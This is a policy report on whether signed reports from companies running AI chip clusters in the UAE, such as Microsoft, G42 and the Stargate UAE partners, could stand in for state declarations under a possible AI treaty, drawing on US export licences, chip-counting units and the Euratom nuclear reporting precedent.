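# Company reports in place of state declarations for AI clusters in the Gulf

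## What a treaty declaration is, and who runs the Gulf AI clusters

Training and running the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Companies house these chips in data centers and connect them into clusters, groups of chips that can work together on one job. If states ever agree to limit AI development, somebody will probably have to tell the other parties where the big clusters are, how many chips they hold and what those chips are used for. The standard tool for this in arms control is the declaration, a formal statement that a treaty obliges a party to make about facilities, equipment or activities. States make these declarations, on the usual assumption that they can account for what is on their territory.

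That assumption fits the Persian Gulf poorly. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the site of one of the largest AI data center projects outside the United States, and American companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI run, or will run, much of the computing there. The engineers who know how many chips are switched on therefore work for foreign firms. This is the reason for considering an operator attestation, a signed statement by the company running a cluster about its chips, customers or computing jobs. The question is how much of a state's declaration such a statement could replace.

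### What a declaration does

A declaration is a claim that others can check against evidence. Suppose an inspector counts 40,000 chips in a building. If the treaty body (the international organisation that receives and checks declarations) has a declaration of 25,000 on file, she has found a discrepancy of 15,000 that somebody must explain. Without a declaration, she would have nothing to compare her count with. Satellite images, customs records and a whistleblower's testimony also become more useful when there is a declaration to compare them with.

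The other function of a declaration is legal. If a treaty requires declarations, a false one is a breach, whatever the purpose of what it hides. For example, a treaty might require states to declare all their clusters and allow clusters of any size, but forbid training models above some limit. A state that concealed a cluster would breach this treaty even if the cluster had only answered customer-service questions, and its accusers would not need to prove what ran there. This matters more for computing than for most weapons, because a chip looks the same whatever it has computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, points out that if a state refuses to cooperate, other parties could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could also define the refusal itself as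 a procedural violation.

Nuclear inspectors judge whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing declarable. Suppose a country has three clusters of 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 chips and truthfully declares only the first two. Inspectors visit both and count the declared number of chips at each. The declaration is correct, but it omits half the chips in the country, and more visits to the two declared sites will never reveal the omission. If the country instead declares all three clusters but reports only 10,000 chips at the third, the list of sites is complete but one number is false, and a single visit could expose it.

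Baker and colleagues divide AI verification along nearly the same line. One part is confirming that declared uses of computing comply with the rules. The other is confirming that there are no undeclared uses, which they split into two tasks: accounting for everything that happens at known data centers, and ruling out hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A declaration can therefore be incomplete because a whole site is missing, or because some chips at a listed site do work that nobody has reported. A company can in principle report on all the work done at its own site, but it has no special knowledge of whether other sites are missing from the list.

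Whether a declaration is complete also depends on what the treaty requires countries to declare. If the threshold were 25,000 chips, the country in the example would not have to declare its smallest cluster, and it would have a reason to build more clusters of that size. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, which would exclude most university and small-business computing.

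### What an AI declaration would probably contain

No treaty has fixed the contents, so the following list is an inference from what a limit on AI development would need.

- **Location.** Coordinates and the outline of the site. Even this can be sensitive. The site of the largest Emirati project was not public knowledge when Iran's armed forces issued a map in April 2026 that purported to show it. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that it lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A host in that position might give the coordinates to the treaty body and object to publishing them.
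- **Chip type and number.** Both, because chips differ greatly in speed. One common unit is the A100-equivalent, which expresses capacity as a number of Nvidia A100 chips of the same total performance. Ten thousand chips that are each three times as fast as an A100 count as 30,000.
- **Power.** The electricity the site can draw, in megawatts. This puts a ceiling on how many chips can run at once.
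- **Owner.** Of the land, the building and the chips, which may mean three different names.
- **Operator.** The company that runs the cluster day to day, whoever owns the rest.
- **Tenants.** The customers that use its capacity. They can be anywhere, since people use AI chips over a network. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the country in late 2024, warns that someone could divert computing power even while the hardware stays physically secure.
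- **Workloads.** The computing jobs themselves, such as training a model or answering users' requests. For Baker and colleagues most of the verification problem comes down to this entry: identifying which models, data and code somebody used, so that others can run tests on them. Companies guard that information closely, and the paper prefers reporting methods that keep it confidential.

The entries run roughly from things an outsider could observe, such as a building of this size in satellite images, to things only a company's own records can show, such as its list of tenants.

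### The state of the talks

At the start of December 2026, no AI treaty in force required declarations. The closest thing to a negotiation between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is a dialogue that has so far had other aims.

The United States and China held the first round of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely apart from the name. Each describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. In November Treasury Secretary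 Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this would require either country to list any data centers.

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the one substantive rule to emerge. Bessent told CNBC after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This is a weak basis for a treaty, because the understanding appears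 in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also concerns the use of AI in war rather than who owns how many chips.

The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published a result by the start of December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A declaration duty would be a surprising result, because Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA reported. His Commerce Department also tightened China's access to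 advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers can rent.

The treaty is therefore hypothetical, but the clusters are being built now, and their contracts will largely determine who holds the records that a treaty body would want to see.

### Who does what at a cluster

"Who runs it?" has several answers at a modern data center, because at least four roles are involved and different companies can fill them.

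The landowner and builder provides the site, the shell, the grid connection and the cooling. It knows how much power each hall draws but may never open a server cabinet. The chip owner has the invoices and serial numbers for the hardware. The operator's staff run the cluster from day to day, installing software, replacing failed parts and assigning capacity. The tenant is the customer whose workload runs on the chips, and it knows best what that workload is. One company can fill more than one of these roles. A hyperscaler, meaning a company such as Microsoft or Oracle that runs very large data centers and rents out computing, often owns the chips it operates and uses some of them itself.

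**Stargate UAE** is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a campus meant to reach 5 gigawatts. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said the Emirati company G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Khazna Data Centres, a unit of G42, is the developer, according to *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, January 2026). The other partners are the chip designer Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

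The first phase, of 200 megawatts, was due in 2026 and has slipped at least a little. In late 2025 the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala expected it in the third quarter of 2026. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington said that the first chips had arrived in the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By October the phase was almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. By the start of December, none of the partners appears to have announced that the phase was running. A declaration written then might have had to list a site with power and chips but no workloads.

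A declaration would also have had to settle what "Stargate UAE" refers to. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, uses the name for the 1-gigawatt cluster, which costs $30 billion and is part of a 26-square-kilometer campus. Cabral uses it for the whole 5-gigawatt campus, and puts the cost of the campus at more than $30 billion and its area at 19.2 square kilometers. An inspector would need to know which is meant, because a fivefold difference in power could mean a fivefold difference in chips. After the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials are also considering spreading the later phases across the country, which would turn one entry in the declaration into several.

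It is hard to tell from the public record who will fill two of the four roles, chip owner and tenant. Neither Reuters nor Cabral reports who will own the chips. OpenAI will presumably be a heavy user of the cluster it helps to operate, so operator and tenant would partly be the same company. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, so the host government could also become a customer.

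**Microsoft's capacity** in the UAE has a simpler structure. Khazna is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the country, according to CSIS, and houses part of what Microsoft runs there. Microsoft is the operator, and in late 2024 the US government reportedly approved export licences for advanced chips going to a Microsoft-operated facility. The tenants are therefore Microsoft and its cloud customers. The companies are also linked by investment, since Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42, Khazna's parent. CSIS researchers toured one site and call it a "G42 data center" in one place and a "G42/Microsoft data center" in another. Both names are defensible, but they would produce different entries on a form that asked only who the data center belonged to.

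Group 42 Holding (G42), which appears in both cases, is an Abu Dhabi technology firm that CSIS describes as the UAE's national champion in AI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs and controls it. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, and the head of a sovereign wealth empire reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. As of 2021, G42 held 60 percent of Khazna, and the state-owned telecommunications company e& held the other 40 percent. Those shares may have changed, but Cabral still described Khazna as a G42 unit in 2026.

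The Emirati government hardly needs an American company to tell it where the buildings are or how much electricity they use, because a firm under its own national security adviser built them. But it may not know how many chips are working, who the tenants are, or what workloads they run.

### Substitute, feed or check

"Using operators' reports" can mean three arrangements. In each, the UAE is the host state, where the cluster is located, and the United States is the home state, where the operator has its headquarters. The reports must convince a rival state, here chiefly China, meaning a treaty party with strong reasons to doubt both the host and home states.

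- **Substitute.** The treaty body accepts the operator's signed report, and the UAE makes no declaration for that cluster.
- **Feed.** The UAE makes the declaration and takes some of its numbers from the operator.
- **Check.** The UAE declares from its own sources, the operator reports separately to the treaty body, and inspectors compare the two.

The arrangements differ most in what happens when a number turns out to be wrong. If the operator's report feeds the declaration, the UAE has made a false statement and must answer for it, even if the company misled it. If the report is a check, inspectors can use a mismatch to decide where to look, provided the two sets of figures were compiled independently. If the report is a substitute, it is unclear who has broken the treaty, because Microsoft would not be a party to it. The drafters would have to make either the host state or the home state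 answerable for the company's report.

When company reports replace state declarations, the record can also be incomplete without anyone lying. If a different company runs each of the three clusters in the earlier example, two may file accurate reports while the treaty body has never heard of the third. The treaty body's records would then be missing half the country's chips, as before.

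## What the operators report today, and to whom

The Gulf's operators report to the US government, because American export controls apply to the chips they use and there is no treaty body to report to. They also publish a few figures of their own choosing. These reports are the closest existing equivalent to an operator attestation, so they give some idea of which entries in a declaration a company could already fill in. Reporting to the US government has probably shrunk since July 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped requiring export licences for chips going to the main operators in the UAE. Many of the conditions in those licences appear to have ended too.

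### Microsoft's licences

An export licence allows a company to ship a stated quantity of goods to a stated recipient. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licence and can attach conditions. Under BIS licensing regulations, a licence is void from the day of issue if the applicant obtained it with a false statement. An application is therefore already much like an operator attestation, with a penalty for false claims. But only the American government reads it. US law keeps licence applications from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

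The public therefore knows the terms of Microsoft's 2024 licence only through unnamed sources. They described two main conditions, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. First, Microsoft had to deny access to the facility to personnel from "Group D:5" countries, which are under US arms embargoes and include China, and to anyone on BIS's list of restricted organisations. This covered people physically in China and anyone working for an organisation headquartered there. Since it applied to people in China, the condition presumably covered network access as well as entry to the building in Abu Dhabi. Second, nobody could use the facility or its chips to train models for people from Group D:5 countries.

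To obey these conditions, Microsoft had to know who its customers worked for and whether a computing job was training a model. This information roughly matches the tenant and workload entries in a declaration. It is unclear from the sources whether Microsoft had to send such records to the US government or only act on them.

A year later, in November 2025, Microsoft (2025) itself announced that its earlier licences had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, in a mix of A100s and the faster H100s and H200s. That September, the Commerce Department had approved new licences for Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s in the form of GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip. The 60,400 figure is a ceiling on future shipments, so it would not have belonged in a declaration of the chips in the country at the time.

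The announcement gives little detail on the other entries. Microsoft says it uses the chips to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and to support applications such as its own Copilot. It does not break down the total by site, list its tenants, or give the share of capacity used for training.

Companies also set rules by private contract. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which despite its name is a contract between the two companies, drafted in close consultation with both governments. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and "know your customer" checks, which verify who a customer is. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system around the agreement, but its announcement contains no audit results. China is not a party and would have no obvious right to see the records the contract produces.

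### How many chips is 60,400?

Microsoft was careful about its unit, but some outlets that repeated the number were not. The Associated Press wrote in *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), published by Fortune, that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* gave the figure as "60,400 units" of the GB300. The real number of chips is far smaller, because one GB300 has the computing power of several A100s.

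One way to convert the figure is to compare the two chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 360 petaFLOPS, where one petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second, so each chip runs at 360 ÷ 72 = 5 petaFLOPS. Nvidia's figure for an A100 on the same basis is 0.624 petaFLOPS. A GB300 therefore counts as 5 ÷ 0.624, or about 8 A100s, and 60,400 A100-equivalents are about 7,500 GB300s. If Microsoft had been allowed to ship 60,400 GB300s, they would have come to about 484,000 A100-equivalents.

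Both speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by letting the chip skip some calculations that involve zeros. Using the speed with sparsity for the GB300 but not for the A100 would halve the calculated number of chips.

A different measure can give a different answer even when no one has made a mistake. US export controls rate a chip by multiplying its speed without sparsity by the number of bits in each calculation, and taking the highest result. The GB300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, a rack reaches about 1.1 exaFLOPS (1,100 petaFLOPS) without sparsity. By this measure, each GB300 chip counts as about 12 A100s.

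| Basis of comparison | One GB300 counts as | 60,400 A100-equivalents are |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, sparsity for both chips | 8 A100s | about 7,500 GB300s |
| Export-control rating, no sparsity | 12 A100s | about 5,000 GB300s |
| 16-bit speed, sparsity for the GB300 only (a mistake) | 16 A100s | about 3,800 GB300s |

Microsoft's announcement does not give its conversion formula, so an inspector who counted 5,000 GB300s and one who counted 7,500 could each conclude that the company had shipped exactly what it was allowed to. The older figure is also imprecise. An H100 or H200 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 21,500 A100-equivalents could be from about 6,800 to nearly 21,500 chips, depending on the mix.

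The unit used to measure a cluster can determine whether it needs declaring. Suppose Microsoft put all its new GB300s in one building. Under a threshold of 25,000 chips, it would have nothing to declare, but under a threshold of 25,000 A100-equivalents, the cluster would be more than twice the limit. The safest form would list the number of chips of each model and leave the treaty body to convert them, using a formula that the treaty fixes in advance.

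### The approvals for G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the Commerce Department also approved sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By the 16-bit measure, that is about 280,000 A100-equivalents, more than four times the 60,400 that Microsoft's new licences allowed.

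The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the phrase a "vague mandate" in January 2026 and urged the department to publish the details so that chipmakers and data center operators could plan around them. The details also matter for a treaty, because they determine whether G42 already compiles much of what a declaration would contain. It would if it had to send BIS a monthly count of chips at each site, but not if it only had to report thefts and break-ins, and the public wording is consistent with either.

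Some licences also require the company to hire a third-party security consultant to check whether the site meets the licence's security conditions. In principle this improves on paperwork, since a consultant can visit the site and test whether a barred person could get in or log on. The public accounts of Microsoft's and G42's licences do not mention consultants, so it is unclear whether any have worked at the Emirati sites. Consultants also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company they check. Their findings would normally go to that company and to Washington, so a rival state would not see them.

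### Chips without licences

On 10 July 2026 BIS changed its rules so that chips can go to approved recipients in the UAE without a licence, according to the official text in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The approved recipients are Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned companies. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence.

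Exporters must still keep shipment records for five years and file in the Automated Export System, the US government's electronic record of goods leaving the country. The rule confirms the filing requirement for shipments under a related exemption, Strategic Trade Authorization, which the eight American companies can use but G42 cannot, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026). Other chip shipments from the United States would normally need a filing because of their value.

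A treaty body could use these records to check a declared number of chips, but they have two large gaps. They show what a company shipped and to whom, but not whether a chip that arrived in 2026 is still in the same building in 2028. Also, servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi would not normally appear in a system for goods leaving the United States. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who could investigate some of this locally with the Emirati authorities.

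The department can also no longer work out the most that each company may import by adding up its licences. BIS licences for goods state a maximum quantity, but licence-free exports have no such limit. G42 could now buy "millions of AI chips", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), although only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached it before the rule.

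### The conditions that lapsed

Dropping the licence requirement affects chips that are already installed. Under BIS regulations, once goods can be exported without a licence, exporters and foreign recipients are no longer bound by licence conditions that would not apply to a licence-free export. BIS applies the same principle to a separate scheme for pre-approved recipients. Its *SNAP-R FAQs* explain that the old conditions stop applying to "the ongoing use" of the goods as well as to new shipments. Microsoft's reported 2024 licence conditions have therefore probably ended, if its chips qualify for the new treatment. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion about China's remote access to Emirati data centers, because the limits on that access were in licences that no longer apply.

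A separate part of the export regulations restricts certain users and uses regardless of those licences. According to the law firm Covington (2026), a company still needs a licence to supply chips to a party headquartered in China. It may also need one if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train a model on behalf of such a party for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

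The July rule is narrower than the reported 2024 condition. Suppose a Chinese games company wanted to rent Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi to train a model that draws characters. The 2024 licence would have forbidden this. Under the July rule, Microsoft could probably have agreed unless it had reason to suspect a military purpose. The Commerce Department may have closed part of this gap in November 2026, when it tightened Chinese customers' access to chips in overseas data centers.

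The change affects reporting as well as security. A company that must refuse all training for Chinese customers has to find out which jobs are training and who ordered them. Under a narrower rule, it has less reason to collect that information, and so less to put in an attestation later. G42's "reporting requirements" may have lapsed if the department had written them into its licences. It is unclear whether G42 has a separate agreement that keeps them in force.

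### Whether tenants count as end users

Chips can go to the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. If a cloud tenant were an end user, Microsoft would need to check every tenant against that list, and the results, which BIS could ask to see, would in effect be a register of tenants.

A tenant probably does not count as an end user under the rule. The rule takes its definition of an end user from a section of the BIS regulations on the parties to an export, such as the purchaser and the intermediaries who handle the goods. That section defines an end user as a person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported items, and a tenant uses the chips over a network without receiving them. BIS has also traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service, not as an export of the chips.

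The commercial consequences support the same conclusion. Microsoft says its chips in the UAE serve public and private organisations across the economy, as well as consumers. Almost none of these customers are on a list of eight American companies, two Emirati ones and the government. If they all counted as end users, Microsoft could hardly run a public cloud on licence-free chips, which would defeat much of the purpose of the exemption.

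The rule does not directly address cloud customers, however, so it is unclear whether some of them count as end users. A tenant that rented a whole building for five years and sent its own engineers to run the machines would look much more like an end user than someone who asks Copilot to summarise an email. The question may rarely come up at Stargate UAE at first, because OpenAI and Oracle are both on the approved list.

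### Whether G42 becomes American

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep it.

Nobody outside the government seems sure what that means. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes it to mean companies headquartered in the United States. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, in November 2026 that they had never seen such a clause. The clause might require only incorporation in an American state, or it might require selling a majority stake to an American company. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about such a sale. G42 has said only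 that it keeps assessing its options and will comply with applicable requirements.

A conversion would change who can demand G42's records because, as EnterpriseAM points out, American investigators with a warrant can obtain data from American companies wherever it is stored. G42 sells computing to governments partly by promising that their data will stay outside foreign control, and it first began building secure systems in response to the US law that gives investigators this power, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A conversion would also weaken one of the UAE's advantages as a declaring state, because the firm that builds the sites would no longer be Emirati.

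### G42's assurance framework

In February 2026 G42 announced the most ambitious reporting plan in the Gulf, stating its "intent to develop and implement" a system for tracking the advanced American chips in its data centers.

- **Location checks.** The system would verify where each regulated chip is and who physically controls it.
- **Continuous visibility.** A "common operating picture" would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The company also promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators.
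- **Token-level tracking.** A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. G42 intends to use cryptography to track computing at this level, so that it can check the origin and authorised use of workloads.

If all this worked, it would cover most of the entries in a declaration and update them far more often than an annual form. G42's announcement does not explain how the token tracking would work, and even a working system might not convince an outsider. The intended audience is US policymakers. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that the system could give "American policymakers" total transparency, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). Helberg described the system as voluntary, so G42 could presumably change or drop it.

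Descriptions of the system's progress are hard to reconcile. When G42 received its chip approval in November 2025, it said the licensing "builds on a common operating picture", according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Three months later it announced only that it intended to develop one. After the US and UAE governments met in March 2026, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

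The strongest claim is more recent and comes from the UAE Embassy, whose web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that G42 "is piloting" the system. The page also mentions the July rule. The embassy writes in the present tense that the system tracks every token and workload on the cluster. It does not say how many chips are in the pilot, name the American partners who can see the data, or publish any results. The embassy has an interest in making the system sound finished, since the page exists to promote the partnership. A pilot may well have begun between March and the summer, but the public evidence does not show that the whole system is running.

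The evidence is better for a more ordinary part of the plan, the Regulated Technology Environment where G42 keeps regulated chips. This is a set of secure facilities with access controls, staff screening and continuous logs. The State Department described it as "already operational" in its account of the March meeting. That statement is not an independent audit, but the US government had worked closely with G42 on the design and had its own reasons to want it to work. The logs could be useful to a treaty body because they should show who entered a site or used its machines, and when.

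G42's plan would cover only some of the Gulf's clusters. Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 both uses and owns, which leaves out the chips Microsoft owns and operates. Whether the plan would cover Stargate UAE may depend on who turns out to own the chips there.

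## The case for accepting operators' reports

Microsoft's signed report could reasonably replace the UAE's declaration for the company's clusters in Abu Dhabi, even though this may seem to excuse the host state from its obligations. An Emirati ministry's declaration would mostly copy Microsoft's records, and the officials copying them would understand them less well than the engineers who keep them.

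### Records a ministry would have to ask for

An official filling in the form would need at least three sets of records, all kept by the operator: the inventory of chips in each rack, the bills showing how much capacity each tenant used, and the logs of who connected to the machines. If the ministry asks for each number and copies it onto the form, it can introduce errors but adds no information.

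Operators may also be able to see what kind of work their customers are doing. G42's data centers collect telemetry, or automatic measurements from the equipment. According to Semafor, changes in computing use can alert G42 that a customer may be training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. A ministry that knew only the site's total electricity use could not tell which customer was responsible.

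The records do have gaps, because companies mostly collect what they need for their own business. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper on AI exports by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reports that the company could not reliably identify every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers that day. If a treaty required users' nationalities, an honest company might have to leave some blank, and a ministry would have to do the same because it would get the information from that company.

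Operators can also report more often. Suppose the UAE declares its chips once a year, as of 31 December, and 10,000 more arrive in January. The treaty body might not hear of them for a year, which is long enough to start and finish a large training run. With monthly reports from the operator, it would hear within weeks, and an automatic feed from the cluster could cut the delay to hours. *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, from Middle East AI News, likewise presents G42's tracking plan as an alternative to relying on periodic audits.

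However, these arguments support using company reports to prepare state declarations about as well as they support replacing the declarations. The UAE could require monthly figures from Microsoft and forward them under its own name the same day. To show that the state should have no role, supporters need to identify something it would do badly or could not do.

Company reports might make it easier to track chips across borders. Suppose Microsoft moves 5,000 chips from Ireland to Abu Dhabi. If Ireland and the UAE declare on different dates and in different formats, the chips might appear in both declarations or in neither. A single report from Microsoft would show 5,000 fewer chips at the Irish site and 5,000 more in Abu Dhabi, and an inspector could check either site.

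Commercial secrecy is another reason to accept reports from operators. Microsoft and G42 are partners, but both sell cloud computing, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft therefore has a reason to keep its list of tenants from the Emirati government. It might be more willing to give the list to a treaty body that promised to keep it confidential.

### Hosts that cannot or will not declare

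If the United States and China signed a treaty but the UAE did not, the UAE would have no obligations to the treaty body. The United States could still require American companies to report on their clusters abroad, so the treaty body would have some information about clusters in the Gulf.

A reporting duty on American companies would reveal little about AI clusters in the UAE. If Microsoft and G42 had installed all the chips that the Commerce Department had approved for them by November 2025, Microsoft would have 81,900 A100-equivalents there and G42 about 280,000. The duty would cover only Microsoft's, less than a quarter of the total, unless G42 became an American company or reported voluntarily. Inspectors could not count even Microsoft's chips unless the UAE, which had declined to join the agreement, let them into the buildings.

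A host might also join the treaty but lack people who could compile a declaration. A small state with one foreign-run cluster would have little reason to train specialists in chip accounting if it could use the operator's report instead. This argument is weaker for the UAE, which could find specialists at G42, though it would still lack Microsoft's records.

### Penalties at home

An American executive who signs a false report is easier to punish than a state that breaches a treaty by making a false declaration, because the executive can be sent to prison. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids false statements in the reports it requires, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison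 and a fine of up to $1 million.

The US government brings large export cases. In February 2026 BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. It was the second-largest civil penalty in the bureau's history, according to Alvarez & Marsal. In March, prosecutors charged people linked to a major server manufacturer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to send billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China. Both cases mainly concern where goods went, so they provide little evidence of how readily the government would punish a false report about chips that never left their building.

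Section 1001 may also not cover a treaty report, because it applies only to statements on matters within the US government's jurisdiction. If Microsoft sent its report only to a treaty body in Geneva, prosecutors might struggle to show that the law applied. Congress could pass a new law for treaty reports, or Microsoft could file its report with the Commerce Department, which would forward it. Both solutions depend on the company's home state, and the second lets that state read the report first. The criminal penalties also apply only to deliberate violations, so a company would not face them if it used the wrong formula by mistake to convert GB300s into A100-equivalents.

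### Who comes near this view

The people who come closest to this position want company evidence for a different purpose, to convince the US government that American chips are not helping China. G42's announcement ties its tracking plan to US export controls and does not mention a treaty.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who praised the plan, had the same purpose. He was the witness at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026) on 24 February, the day after G42's announcement. According to Combs, he called the plan a pilot for a possible model in which a large company would voluntarily track its computing and verify its end users. Asked about keeping American chips out of China, he said the UAE had worked to address US concerns about transactions involving China. Helberg was recommending company evidence as a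 way to reassure the United States about China, but a treaty would need evidence that also reassured China about the United States.

Alvarez & Marsal makes a more general argument for an approach it calls "verification-by-design", in which a data center continuously produces evidence of its own compliance. The firm discloses that its authors' group helped design G42's Regulated Technology Environment while at another company, and that it is now the US-approved security consultant for an AI supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university. This work gives it unusual experience but also a reason to praise the results.

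G42 provides only weak evidence for the firm's conclusion that the approach is already working. The firm cites AI models that G42 has produced, including the Arabic language model Jais 2, but Jais 2 came out in December 2025, two months before G42 announced that it intended to build the tracking system. A good model shows that the security rules left room for useful work, but it doesn't show that the records were accurate. The firm also concedes that G42 and KAUST had unusual advantages, such as backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licence conditions.

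Even Alvarez & Marsal wants outside overseers to have a permanent role, rather than asking governments to take an operator's word. It also argues that better data on who uses American chips would help the United States exercise leverage over China's AI development, which is unlikely to reassure China.

One proposal that is meant for international agreements relies even less on the operator's word. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, suggest tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular hash and send it to a secure facility for checks. The operator would still supply the data, but a false version would not match the hash.

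### How nuclear operators report under Euratom

The best precedent for direct reporting is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, to which all members of the European Union belong. Nuclear operators in these countries report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which then reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that states do not divert peaceful nuclear material to weapons.

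The Euratom Treaty requires anyone who sets up or operates a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical characteristics to the European Commission (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). The detailed rules are in the Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which took effect in July 2025.

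1. **Before the plant opens,** the operator sends a preliminary description as soon as it has settled the main design options. It sends a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due. The Commission then issues a decision addressed to that operator, which divides the plant into accounting areas and sets the rules for measurements and records.
2. **Every month,** the operator reports all changes in its stock of nuclear material, within 15 days of the month's end. It must file a report even if nothing has changed.
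3. **Every year,** the operator takes a physical inventory and sends the results within 30 days. It must compare what it found with what its books predicted, and report any difference as "material unaccounted for".
4. **If material may have gone missing,** the operator must send a special report as soon as it becomes aware of this.
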